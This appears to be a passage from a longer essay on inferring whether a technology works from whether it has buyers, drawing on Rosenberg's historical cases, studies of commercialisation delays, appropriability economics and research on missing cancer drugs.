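Buyers compare an invention with what they already use, and those older products keep improving. Some of the greatest improvements in wooden sailing ships came between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships appeared. In that period, labour-saving machinery cut the crew a ship needed by two-thirds. Gas lamps improved most shortly after the electric light bulb arrived. Rosenberg admits that the timing may be a coincidence. If competition did cause the improvements, a new technology can lose its first customers by prompting the makers of the old one to improve it.

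The gas turbine was harder to sell to navies than to air forces. By 1950 air forces needed it, because propellers could not take them to the speeds they wanted, but Simpson and Sawyer pointed out that navies already had perfectly good steam engines. An engine life of 500 hours was also acceptable in an aircraft but not in a ship. The two officers reported that people still occasionally asked, "in all sincerity", whether the gas turbine would work, even though jets were already flying with it.

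Simpson and Sawyer looked for a job in which the gas turbine's short life would not matter. According to wartime records, destroyers used the top 70% of their engine power for less than 1% of their operating lives. Simpson and Sawyer proposed a small steam engine for ordinary cruising, with light gas turbines to add power for the rare sprints. They estimated that this would save about 260 tons per ship. A technology that is too poor or expensive for a market as a whole may still suit a small part of it, and its first buyers often come from that part.

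Rosenberg calls the flight performance of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, a spectacular success, but the plane cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Its finances are strong evidence that supersonic travel was worth less to passengers than it cost to provide. They don't show that supersonic travel was impossible, since Concorde was carrying people faster than sound while it lost the money.

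### Complementary technologies: the laser and the O-ring

Sometimes an invention is good enough and cheap enough, but nobody has yet developed what would make it useful. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that the patent department at Bell, the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser. The lawyers said that light waves had never been important to communications, so the invention had little bearing on Bell's business.

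A laser can send signals by light, but a telephone company also needs something to carry the light from one city to another. In the early 1960s, optical fibre, the thin glass strand that now does this, was still too crude to carry telephone calls. Once engineers had improved it, lasers and fibre together transformed the telephone industry. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at a time. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000, and cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

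In 1960, d for the use of lasers in telephone networks was close to zero, so a lack of interest from telephone companies was almost no evidence of whether lasers worked. To estimate d at the time, someone would have had to know that fibre was the missing part and guess when it would arrive. Even specialists found this hard. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published in 1981, that does not discuss fibre optics.

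The missing complement may also be a larger technology that needs the invention as a part. Niels Christensen, an independent inventor, developed the O-ring while working on car brakes and patented it in 1937. It is a rubber ring that sits in a groove and stops fluid from leaking. According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* (1996), he could not interest manufacturers until the United States began building aircraft in large numbers for the Second World War.

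Aircraft designers spent the 1930s deciding whether wheels should fold away in flight. Folding them reduced drag, but the hydraulic cylinders that raised and lowered them had leather seals, which leaked and needed expensive maintenance. At low speeds it was often simpler to leave the wheels down and put a streamlined cover over them. Folding wheels were clearly better above 200 to 250 miles an hour, and so there was suddenly a market for Christensen's O-ring, which nobody had wanted in 1937 even though it sealed just as well then.

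### The surrounding system

Some inventions lack a single complementary technology, while others need new or changed equipment, habits and laws. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they could get the full benefit of electric motors, and a cheaper way to generate electricity does little to lower customers' bills until somebody also improves the lines that deliver it. People tend to judge such inventions by how well they fit the old arrangement. In the 1830s and 1840s, they saw railways as a way to bring goods to the canals from places where the land was unsuitable for digging one, and the market for that was limited.

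The system an invention depends on includes what people know. A PET scanner measures processes inside the body, such as how a brain tumour responds to a drug. When Rosenberg was writing, the scanners worked and produced detailed measurements, but doctors often could not yet say what these meant for a patient. This gap in knowledge and the scanners' huge cost limited the use of PET in hospitals.

A working invention also needs permission. In a comment printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that, besides asking whether an invention will work, an inventor has to ask "What will my neighbors say?" and whether the US Food and Drug Administration will approve it. Angry neighbours burned down the workshop of Barthélemy Thimonnier, who invented a sewing machine in France. The question of approval applies to most medical inventions, including the home-made COVID vaccine.

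### Somebody who sees a use

Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected to sell it to steamship companies, newspapers and navies for sending private messages between two points that wires could not connect. For private messages, it was no advantage that anyone within range could listen in. A future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for broadcasting, Sunday sermons, because preachers were the only people who regularly addressed a mass public.

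David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, understood much less about how radio worked than Marconi did, but he had a better idea of what people would want from it. He pictured a radio in every household, bringing in news and music, and after the First World War he made this happen at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The leading authority on an invention can therefore be a poor judge of its market. This weakens the argument that a machine has no use because its most knowledgeable admirers cannot name one.

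In 1956 Howard Aiken, a pioneer of the computer at Harvard, said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to be suited to preparing department store bills, he would regard it as "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever encountered. The same basic machine can do both jobs, because both consist of following instructions for handling numbers.

Firms may not be looking very hard for new uses either. Surveys that Rosenberg cites found that about 80% of research and development spending went into improving existing products. That weakens premise 2 of the market-demand test, because most of the researchers who might notice a valuable invention are working on existing products instead, usually for good commercial reasons.

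Even a capable company may drop a technology too early, having tried only the wrong version for the wrong customers. RCA and Ampex, the American pioneers of the video cassette recorder, gave up long before they had a truly usable product. The original American idea was to sell the machines to television stations. Matsushita and Sony saw a much larger market in homes, provided that a cassette could hold enough video, and were confident they could bring the cost down. They made thousands of small improvements, and the recorder became one of Japan's largest exports.

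People failed to foresee the largest markets for radio and the steam engine, but both inventions already had smaller ones. Ships carried Marconi's radios long before anyone broadcast a concert, and the steam engine sold as a pump for flooded mines long before it pulled a train. Anyone who applied the market-demand test by asking whether radio had *any* buyers would have got the right answer. Rosenberg's evidence that people are bad at predicting an invention's eventual importance is stronger than his evidence that working inventions have no customers at all. One modest use is enough for a sale, so d is higher for "some demand" than for any particular use.

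### Western Union and the five computers

Two of the most popular stories about missed opportunities are partly or wholly unreliable. In the first, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turns down an offer to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) presents this as the worst decision in American business history, and Rosenberg repeats the offer and the price as fact. Many versions add an internal memo calling the telephone "idiotic on the face of it".

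The memo is a fabrication, according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which builds on earlier research by Phil Lapsley, a writer on telephone history. It seems to have first appeared in an engineering journal in 1968. The supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railway lawyer and never ran Western Union. The figure of $100,000 comes only from Bell's assistant Thomas Watson, who mentioned it almost 40 years later.

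Some kind of offer was probably made. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, reports that the letters of Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, suggest negotiations from October 1876 to December 1877. But the letterbooks of Western Union's executives don't mention any before February 1878. In January 1878, Hubbard wrote that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patents, and that the valuable features were in Bell's 1877 patents. If he was right, an offer made in 1876 was a worse deal than it looks now.

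Western Union also wanted telephones. It bought patents from two of Bell's rivals, Elisha Gray and Amos Dolbear, hired Thomas Edison to design a better instrument, and competed with Bell until an 1879 settlement divided the telephone and telegraph businesses between them. Orton had told Depew, who was thinking of putting $10,000 into Bell's invention, that it was only a toy, and that if it had any value, Western Union would use Gray's patents to take the business away. A buyer who refuses one seller may only be hoping to get the same thing elsewhere, and contempt from an interested party is very weak evidence about an invention.

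Gray, who had invented a telephone of his own, made a more honest mistake about the telephone's future. IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell* quotes him in November 1876 as calling Bell's "talking telegraph" beautiful as a scientific toy but "of no commercial value".

The second story is that Thomas Watson of IBM (no relation to Bell's assistant) said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Some versions credit the elder Thomas Watson and others his son, who ran the company after him. Fred Shapiro, who edits the *Yale Book of Quotations*, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record he could find was in a 1981 book of failed predictions. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of the elder Watson describes the line as probably apocryphal.

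The most famous story about a missing market seems to come from a product that sold better than its maker expected. IBM's explanation is that people misremembered a 1953 speech, in which the younger Watson told shareholders that the company had taken the plans for the IBM 701 to about 20 likely customers. It expected orders for five machines and got 18. Customers also accepted a much higher price than IBM had first planned. The younger Watson, quoted in History of Computer Communications, said they wanted computers "so badly that we could double the price".

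Aiken did make a similar remark, that one or two computers would be enough, but Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found from the documents that Aiken was talking about one special kind of use. Rosenberg's more general claim about pessimism before 1950 holds up better. The IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* summarises a 2004 study in which Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read forecasts published from the mid-1940s to 1964. Although their article opens with Watson's remark about five computers, they found that experts underrated the computer only before 1950, after which expectations rose sharply.

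### The inventions that nobody remembers

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal". He deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century and considered only technologies with significant economic consequences. The laser alone is enough to refute the claim that a working technology must have buyers. But we cannot use a list of successes to estimate how often a technology without buyers turns out to be real, because the list leaves out those that turned out not to be.

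Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed technologies are real. With d at 0.17 and f at 0.05, as before, 83 of the real ones and 855 of the others have no buyers, so fewer than 9% of the technologies without buyers are real. A historian writing 50 years later could fill a book with the 83 and would have little reason to mention the 855. Readers of that book might well conclude, wrongly, that scepticism about unsold inventions is usually foolish.

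The example gives little support to the market-demand test, though. In it, 10% of all the technologies are real, compared with about 9% of those without buyers. The sceptic is right to doubt nearly all of these inventions, but would have had almost as much reason to doubt them without knowing about their sales.

Luc Soete, an economist who also commented on Rosenberg's paper, raised the selection problem at the time. He suggested that historians may pay attention to certain technologies because their effects were so unexpected, in which case the anecdotes would have little general value. He wanted to see a more complete list of the major technologies of the past two centuries. Even that list would not be enough for our purposes, because it would contain no failures.

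Selection also hides inventions that worked but never sold, and counting them would make d lower than Rosenberg's cases suggest. People remember Concorde, but they forget most such products. Mokyr said in his comment that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within 12 months, though he gave no source. Nearly all of them presumably did what they were meant to do, but shoppers preferred something else.

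Schnaars and Carvalho counted both forecasts that were too low and forecasts that were too high, but they studied only the computer, which succeeded. According to the IT History Society, the telephone company AT&T greatly overestimated demand for its Picturephone, a video telephone, and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones. A proper count would start with inventions listed before their outcomes were known, record which had buyers, and follow all of them for decades.

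Even without such a count, the five conditions help us judge individual cases. Soete pointed out that uncertainty varies between fields, and is probably much greater for a new drug than for the next generation of computer chips. A faster chip goes into machines that people already buy, so most of the conditions hold from the start and a lack of customers would be a bad sign. The laser, by contrast, was not an obvious substitute for anything. Dowsing is more like the chip, because a rod that could find oil would cost almost nothing, need no other invention, fit easily into the work of any exploration crew, and have a use that every oil company understands.

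## How long real technologies have gone without customers

We can use how long past technologies waited for buyers to estimate the chance that a working invention will have them after 20 years. Economists and marketing researchers have measured these waits using patents, trade registers and sales records. Their typical figures range from about 7 years to more than 50, largely because they chose different events as the start and end of the wait.

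Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied 32 household products sold in the United States, from refrigerators to video games. They measured the time from the last patent filed before launch, when the product was more or less finished, to the year when substantial sales records began. The median wait was 7 years. The electric carving knife had no wait, while the dishwasher took 23 years, from 1889 to 1912.

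*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) counts from an earlier point, the first laboratory test of the technology. Its 13 cases include nuclear power, cash machines and flat-screen televisions. The median time to market was 18 years. The median time to "widespread commercialisation", when use of a technology first reaches 20% of its peak, was 32 years.

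A product can also be on sale for a long time before many people buy it. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) examined how long sales of 30 products stayed low before they suddenly climbed, or took off. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the dates for the same products, from which we can calculate a median of 10 years between first sale and take-off. Compact disc players took 2 years and electric blankets took 37.

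Golder, Shacham and Mitra (2009) found that the 29 radical innovations they studied took an average of at least 50 years to go from first concept to mass market.

| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 household products | Last patent before launch | Substantial sales | 7 years (median) |
| 13 energy and consumer technologies | First laboratory test | Market introduction | 18 years (median) |
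| The same 13 | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | 32 years (median) |
| 30 new consumer and industrial products | First sale | Sales take-off | 10 years (median) |
| 29 radical innovations | First concept | Mass market | At least 50 years (mean) |

More ordinary innovations may find customers much faster. Palmberg (2002), in *Successful innovation*, used a database of many types of Finnish innovations and found that the times to reach the market and to break even were "surprisingly short". This is likely in part because many innovations improve something a firm already sells, so they have customers from the start. The long waits in the table are a better guide to technologies that create a new market.

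### Electricity in American factories

Factory electrification shows how much the length of the wait for customers depends on which customers we look for. Rosenberg dates the start of the electric age to the early 1880s, when dynamos, machines that turn motion into electric current, made electricity cheaper. Electrochemical firms, which used the current to make materials such as aluminium, became customers almost immediately.

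Ordinary factories were much slower to adopt electric power. In 1910 only 25% of American factories used it, but by 1930, 75% did. The early adopters were mostly new industries building their first plants, including tobacco products, fabricated metals, transport equipment and electrical machinery. Older industries had factories laid out around steam or water power, and their owners were reluctant to abandon them because many still had years of useful life left.

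Adoption can be slow even when nobody doubts the technology. Suppose factory buildings last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners switch to electricity only when they rebuild. Then 2.5% of factories switch each year, and the last one switches after 40 years. The actual electric share rose by 50 percentage points between 1910 and 1930, which is also 2.5 points a year. The 40-year lifetime is invented, so the match is not evidence that rebuilding set the real pace, but the example shows that owners could switch this slowly without being ignorant or irrational.

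In 1910, some 30 years after the dynamo, three-quarters of American factories still had no electric power. This was evidence of the cost of replacing old factories. It was hardly evidence against electric power, because a quarter of factories were already paying for it. By Rosenberg's account, electrification did not produce significant measured growth in productivity until the 1920s, about 40 years after the dynamo.

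The result of the market-demand test depends heavily on whether we require at least one paying user, adoption by typical users, or a measurable effect on the economy. Most technologies have a paying user decades before they have a measurable effect on the economy.

### A detection rate that rises with age

We can use a list of delays to estimate a detection rate, d(t), which is the chance that a real technology is on sale t years after its invention. The estimate is the share of real technologies in the sample that had reached the market by then. If 8 out of 13 did so within 20 years, d(20) is roughly 8 in 13.

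According to dates given by Gross and colleagues, flat-screen televisions and compact fluorescent bulbs each took 5 years to reach the market. Cash machines, LED lights, lithium-ion batteries, mobile phones, nuclear power and video recorders took between 7 and 19 years. Wind power, cars, the older kind of television, solar power and modern gas-fired power stations took more than 20 years but less than 50.

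The table puts these rates into the rule for missing demand, with f at 0.05 as before.

| Years since invention | On the market, out of 13 | d(t) | No demand: 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.15 | 47% |
| 20 | 8 | 0.62 | 29% |
| 50 | 13 | 1.00 | 0% |

A lack of buyers after 5 years is almost no evidence that a technology is not real. After about 18 years, it halves the odds that the technology is real. After 20 years, it is a serious reason for doubt, but someone with good laboratory evidence who began 90% confident in the technology would still be 78% confident.

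These figures will be wrong for some kinds of technology. Gross and colleagues found that consumer products that replaced an existing one, as flat-screen televisions did, took a median of 27 years from invention to widespread use. Products that created a new market took 35.5 years, and ways of generating electricity took 43. Each group contains only four or five technologies, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions. But the order makes sense, because a replacement can use shops, wiring and habits that already exist. A lack of buyers should therefore count sooner against a better light bulb than against a new kind of power station.

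The last row of the table cannot be right. It implies that a technology still without buyers after 50 years is certainly not real, no matter how strong the laboratory evidence is. This error comes from how the researchers chose their sample.

### The technologies that never sold

Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had succeeded commercially, so all 13 had necessarily reached the market. The samples of household products and new markets have the same limitation. Kohli and colleagues explain that data on failures are harder to get, and that managers want to know how a product will do if it succeeds.

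To correct for this, we need to know the share s of real technologies that ever find buyers. Every d(t) in the table should then be multiplied by s. If s is 0.7, three in ten real technologies never sell, and the detection rate is 0.11 after 5 years, 0.43 after 20 and 0.70 after 50. Someone who began 50% confident that a technology was real should lower that to 48%, 37% and 24% if it still has no buyers at those points.

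The estimate then stays at 24%, however much longer the technology goes without buyers. By year 50, every real technology that will ever sell has already sold, so waiting longer can't help distinguish the remaining real ones from technologies that don't work. The estimate might even slowly rise again, because a useless technology has more time to find a gullible buyer, which raises f.

Nobody knows the value of s. Bayus and colleagues argue that leaving out failures matters less than it seems, because their sample includes products that once looked like failures. By their dates, the electric vacuum cleaner went on sale in 1911 and still had negligible sales in the 1920s. Anyone compiling the list in 1925 would have called it a failure, but its sales took off 23 years after launch.

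The vacuum cleaner is a good warning against giving up on a product too early, but it doesn't show how many products sold equally poorly in 1925 and never recovered. The researchers also checked statistically for selection bias by dividing their 30 products according to how long take-off took and how large it was, and found no significant effect. This check may be adequate for their purpose of explaining prices and the entry of new firms, but it compares successes only with other successes, so it can't show how often products with poor sales never take off.

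Goldfarb, Shane and Thursby used a sample that does include failures, a database of 805 attempts by private firms to commercialise inventions that they had licensed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1980 and 1996. The database still leaves out inventions that no firm thought worth licensing. A firm may abandon a project because the invention doesn't work or because it works but wouldn't be profitable, and only the second kind of failure should lower s.

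### When the clock starts

The choice of starting date can change the result as much as the choice of sample, as solar power shows. Scientists established in the late 1870s that light can produce an electric current in selenium. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and a year later built a solar panel to power telephone lines in Georgia. Gross and colleagues count 37 years from the 1954 cell to 1991, when solar power entered the market for grid electricity in Germany. Starting from the selenium experiments instead gives more than 110 years. If the count starts with the 1954 cell but ends with the telephone lines, it is one year.

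The wait for television also depends on the starting date used in two of the samples. Gross and colleagues start in 1912, when the Russian scientist Boris Rosing used a cathode-ray tube as a display, and count 26 years until the first sets went on sale in the United States. Kohli and colleagues start with a 1927 patent and count 12 years. The starting date could be even more confusing for the zipper, which was first patented in 1893 and patented in its modern form in 1913. Sales did not take off until the 1930s.

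These differences change the rule's result. Of the 32 household products, 30 had substantial sales within 20 years, so using them instead of the 13 technologies in the table makes d(20) 0.94. Someone who began at 50% should then drop to 6% after 20 years without demand, rather than 29%. Part of the gap arises because electric mixers are simpler than nuclear reactors, and part because the years for household products are counted from when the product is nearly finished.

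We can fix this by measuring a new technology's age from the same kind of event we used for the sample. If we use the laboratory-test dates, an idea that nobody has tested in a laboratory has an age of zero, however long people have been talking about it. Einstein worked out the physics behind the laser in 1916, but nobody could buy a laser for more than 40 years because nobody had built one. Someone who counted from 1916 would have mistaken the lack of sales in those years for evidence that buyers had rejected the laser.

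Sceptics have an incentive to count from the first theory, which makes an unsold technology look old, and enthusiasts have an incentive to count from the latest prototype, which makes it look young. The enthusiast's method is harder to detect because a new prototype every few years can keep restarting the count. It is safer to choose the starting event before looking at how long the technology has gone without customers.

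### When the clock stops

The end of the wait also needs to be dated carefully. Gross and colleagues date the car's entry into the American market to 1908, when Ford began making the Model T. But according to Bayus and colleagues, cars had been on sale in the United States since 1890, and as many as 233 firms competed in the market before sales took off in 1909. Gross and colleagues also date the arrival of the cash machine to 1971, although Barclays installed some in London in 1967.

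With the earlier dates, four of the 13 technologies had buyers within 5 years, and nine within 20. A lack of buyers would then lower a 50% estimate that a technology is real to 42% after 5 years and 24% after 20. The first table therefore understates the effect of having no customers at all.

How long a technology goes without customers also depends on the country. Combined-cycle gas turbines, which use their waste heat to generate extra electricity, date from 1949. The first large ones were sold in Japan and France in 1970, but Britain did not get them until 1990, partly because European rules from 1975 restricted the use of gas for generating power. A sceptic in 1985 who looked only at Britain would have missed 15 years of sales elsewhere.

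Sometimes an industry has a lot of commercial activity before it has anything to sell. Moeen and Agarwal (2017), in *Incubation of an industry*, found that agricultural biotechnology took 18 years to get from the scientific breakthrough to a first product. Almost seven times as many firms invested in the technology as ever sold a product based on it. Many of the others made money by selling their knowledge, or the whole company, to another firm. Someone who counted only products would have missed the industry for 18 years and concluded that most of these firms had failed.

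### Whether the wait is getting shorter

If new technologies now reach buyers much faster than old ones did, estimates of d based on historical delays are too low, and a lack of buyers should count against a technology sooner. Kohli and colleagues found no sign of such a speedup for household products. The correlation between a product's launch year and how long it had waited before launch was 0.02, practically zero.

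The time from first sale to take-off seems to have fallen. In the dates listed by Bayus and colleagues, the median is 15 years for the 23 products first sold before 1970 and 6 years for the seven first sold later. But part of this difference comes from when the list was made. The researchers had assembled it by 2002, so it could include recent products only if they took off quickly. It could not include a product that first sold in 1984 and took off 30 years later.

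Gross and colleagues also found that newer technologies appeared to spread faster, but noted a similar problem. If a product's sales are still growing, the date when it reached 20% of its peak will move later as the peak rises. This effect can be large. The number of American cars kept rising for most of the twentieth century, so the car did not reach 20% of its 2014 level until 1954, 69 years after its invention.

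Software should take off faster, but we can't confirm this from these samples because they include only physical goods. A finished program can be copied without a factory, and anyone with a suitable device and an internet connection can get it the same day. That removes much of the delay between first sale and take-off. Suppose a useful program had an 80% chance of finding visible demand within 5 years. Five years without users would then lower a 50% estimate that a program is useful to 17%, compared with 47% for the technologies in the table.

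This applies only to a finished program that people can use without changing much else. The personal computer, for comparison, was an idea in the 1950s and technically possible in the 1960s, but it first went on sale in 1974, and sales took off in 1982. The low cost of copying software does not shorten the years of research needed before a program works well enough to distribute.

Organisations that buy software can still be slow to reorganise around it. In 1996 Rosenberg tried to explain the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He suspected that firms were reorganising around the computer as slowly as they had once rebuilt their factories around the electric motor. If he was right, software should gain its first paying users quickly, and having none after several years is a bad sign. Large measured gains in productivity could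 still take decades, so their absence is much weaker evidence that the software doesn't work.

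## Why a useful technology may find no supplier

The technologies in those samples all reached the market, so somebody must have expected to make money by supplying them. Other technologies could work, and be worth far more than they cost, without giving anyone reason to expect a profit from supplying them. Economists explain many of these cases by *appropriability*, the share of a technology's benefit that its supplier can collect as income.

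Suppose a treatment would cost $200 million to develop and would be worth $1 billion to patients. A firm that could collect 30% of that benefit would develop it, but at 10% the firm would lose $100 million. Low shares seem to be normal. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites estimates that drug companies collect only 2–20% of the value of their innovations to society, even though their industry relies heavily on patents.

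### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Inventors can struggle to profit from selling knowledge because buyers can copy it, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Someone who buys a recipe for cheaper steel, unlike someone who buys a loaf of bread, can copy it at almost no cost and sell the copies. Without legal protection, the inventor may therefore make only one sale. The inventor could keep the recipe secret and use it, but may not own a steelworks.

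Even the first sale is difficult, because buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay. Arrow called this a "fundamental paradox". The Wright brothers reached a similar deadlock with the British, who wanted to see a flight before signing anything.

Patents help by letting an inventor show a buyer the idea without losing the right to charge for it, but they cover only part of what an inventor contributes. In Arrow's example, an inventor finds through testing that a metal resists high heat. The law could perhaps make everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance pay the inventor. Other inventors may then test chemically related metals, and they and their customers would owe the first inventor something too. Arrow thought that a patent law able to collect all these payments would have to be "unimaginably complex and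 subtle".

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that private firms would do too little research, especially in basic science, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Risk adds to the shortfall because inventors cannot insure against failure. A policy that paid out for failed inventions would leave them with little reason to succeed.

Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). A basic discovery may help with a wide range of inventions that nobody can predict, so a firm that pays for it usually can't use or sell most of the results. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson thought his main points had held up, but that he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent natural phenomena. Nearly a century before the 2006 paper, an American court had allowed a patent on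 purified adrenaline because the hormone is never pure in the body. Nelson did not welcome such patents because, although they make a discovery easier to charge for, they also let the owner keep other researchers away from it.

Terence Kealey, a biomedical scientist, argues that industry and philanthropy would support the research society needs without public money. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives Nelson's reply that private firms do virtually all drug development but rely greatly on publicly funded knowledge. Their reliance on this knowledge does not show that nobody else would have funded the research.

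The argument is most convincing when a supplier could not charge anyone. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial to test whether a particular exercise pattern prevents heart disease. The answer could be very valuable, but a firm that paid for the trial could not stop people from exercising that way for free.

A firm's existing business can also make an invention less attractive. Suppose a monopoly earns $60 million a year, and a drastically cheaper process would raise this to $100 million. The process is worth only $40 million a year to the monopoly, because most of the new profit replaces profit it already has. By Arrow's reasoning, an inventor who licensed the same process to a competitive industry could collect the full $100 million. Sometimes established firms do not see the profit in a radical invention, and new firms have to develop it. Nelson's survey *The Economics of Invention*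 (1959) gives radio and the jet engine as examples.

Low appropriability can explain a lack of buyers for some technologies but not for others. An oil company that could find oil by dowsing could keep the method secret and still collect much of the benefit by buying drilling rights in the right places. The detection rate, d, is therefore high for dowsing and low for advice that anyone can follow without paying.

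### Money that arrives late

A supplier who could collect the whole benefit may still decline if it arrives too late. Investors *discount* future income, which means working out how much money they would have to invest today to end up with the same sum. At an annual rate of return r, a payment due in t years is worth the payment divided by (1 + r)ᵗ. For $1 billion due in 30 years, this gives:

- at 10%, $1 billion ÷ 1.10³⁰, or about $57 million
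- at 3%, $1 billion ÷ 1.03³⁰, or about $412 million

A project that costs $200 million today and pays $1 billion in 30 years is a bad investment at a discount rate of 10% and a good one at 3%. Firms tend to use higher rates than governments, partly because governments can bear risk more easily. Some economists also think company managers are too impatient. A firm can therefore reject the project even if it is certain the technology will work.

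### The missing cancer drugs

Delay does extra harm when a supplier depends on a patent. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before they begin clinical trials, because a rival might patent the drug first. A company that files just before a 3-year trial has up to 17 years of protected sales, compared with up to 2 years if the trial takes 18.

Suppose each of these drugs would earn $100 million a year while protected and nothing afterwards. At a 10% discount rate, the faster drug is worth about $663 million to the company when it files the patent, and the slower one about $34 million. If both drugs would help patients equally forever, and society also discounts at 10%, the slower drug's benefits are worth about a quarter as much as the faster one's, but the company's income from it is worth only about a twentieth as much.

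American law reduces this gap. Some drugs get an extra half-year of protection for each year in trials, up to five extra years, as long as the total after approval is no more than 14 years. The slower drug would then have 7 protected years and be worth about $96 million, still only a seventh of the faster one's value.

Budish and colleagues investigated whether such incentives keep useful cancer drugs off the market. In the five years before their study, US regulators approved eight new drugs for lung cancer, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended patients' survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer.

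A cancer trial usually has to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so it takes longest when patients would have lived for many years anyway. For example, a biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose prostate cancer had not spread. Both trials were published in 2011.

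Economists matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials. Cancers that had not spread, with a rate of about 70%, had just over 6,000. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) says this pattern could have "more innocent explanations". Patients with deadlier cancers may want new drugs more, or existing treatments for early cancers may be harder to improve on. Firms would then be responding sensibly to demand and to the state of the science.

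To test this, the economists looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system. Regulators accept blood cell counts and related measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works. Researchers call such a stand-in for survival a *surrogate endpoint*, and it lets them finish a trial before they know how long the patients will live.

Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number did not fall as survival rose. This is evidence against low demand or difficult science as the explanation for the shortage of trials for early cancers, because either should have caused the same shortage in blood cancers. Among the deadliest cancers, for which a survival trial is quick anyway, blood cancers did not clearly have more trials. The economists estimated from this comparison that each extra year of delay reduces research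 investment by 7–23%. If the same percentage applied to every year, an 18-year trial would attract between a third and a fiftieth as much investment as a 3-year trial.

Society also has good reason to prefer quick trials, since patients benefit sooner, so the economists compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each rise of 10 percentage points in five-year survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded ones fell by a further 4.4%. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Each of the six cancer-prevention drugs that US regulators had approved relied on either a surrogate endpoint or a publicly funded trial.

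Finally, the economists estimated how many years of life patients had lost to the delays. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, especially among patients whose prospects were already fairly good. If the other cancers had followed the same pattern, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which the economists converted into 1.07 extra years of life per patient. For all Americans diagnosed in 2003, the total is about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion if each year is valued at $100,000.

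The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. It also includes gains that patients would get from faster trials even if firms' incentives were perfect. The study cannot separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatient managers.

Blood counts may also have made the research easier. Sidney Farber discovered chemotherapy by treating leukaemia in the 1940s, when he could already use white blood cell counts to see whether a drug was working. Cancers that doctors can monitor this way may attract more trials because they are easier to study. The deadliest blood cancers have no clear advantage, which is evidence against this explanation. It isn't decisive, because researchers get quick results from any cancer that kills quickly.

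Budish and colleagues found a link between longer survival and fewer trials, and it became stronger when they allowed for the number of patients. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* presents trial data as contradicting the idea that companies invest less where survival is longer. Companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, most of which have much higher survival rates than stomach or liver cancer at a similar stage. But these four cancers are also common, so a successful drug would have many customers.

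The evidence for surrogate endpoints as a remedy is weaker. *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals* (Brooks, Campone and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, two-thirds of which relied on surrogates. After a median of 4.4 years, only 14% of the drugs approved on surrogates had been shown to help patients live longer. Some of the others may also do so, but no one had shown it. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* adds that researchers must first run many trials to confirm that a surrogate predicts survival, which takes up some of the time the surrogate is supposed to save.

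Firms also have little reason to fund research to find a good surrogate, because their competitors could use the findings too. The publicly funded Framingham Heart Study identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Regulators later accepted both as surrogates, and most of the main heart drugs reached the market on that basis.

### Failures that nobody can profit from fixing

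Charities, universities and governments can supply a technology that firms will not, but they can fail too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, examined how this happens in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls a situation *inexploitable* if no one able to act could profit by correcting it, and *adequate* if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to do good, such as saving 10,000 lives for $100,000. He thinks people confuse the two when they assume, as they often do, that somebody would already have taken up any good idea.

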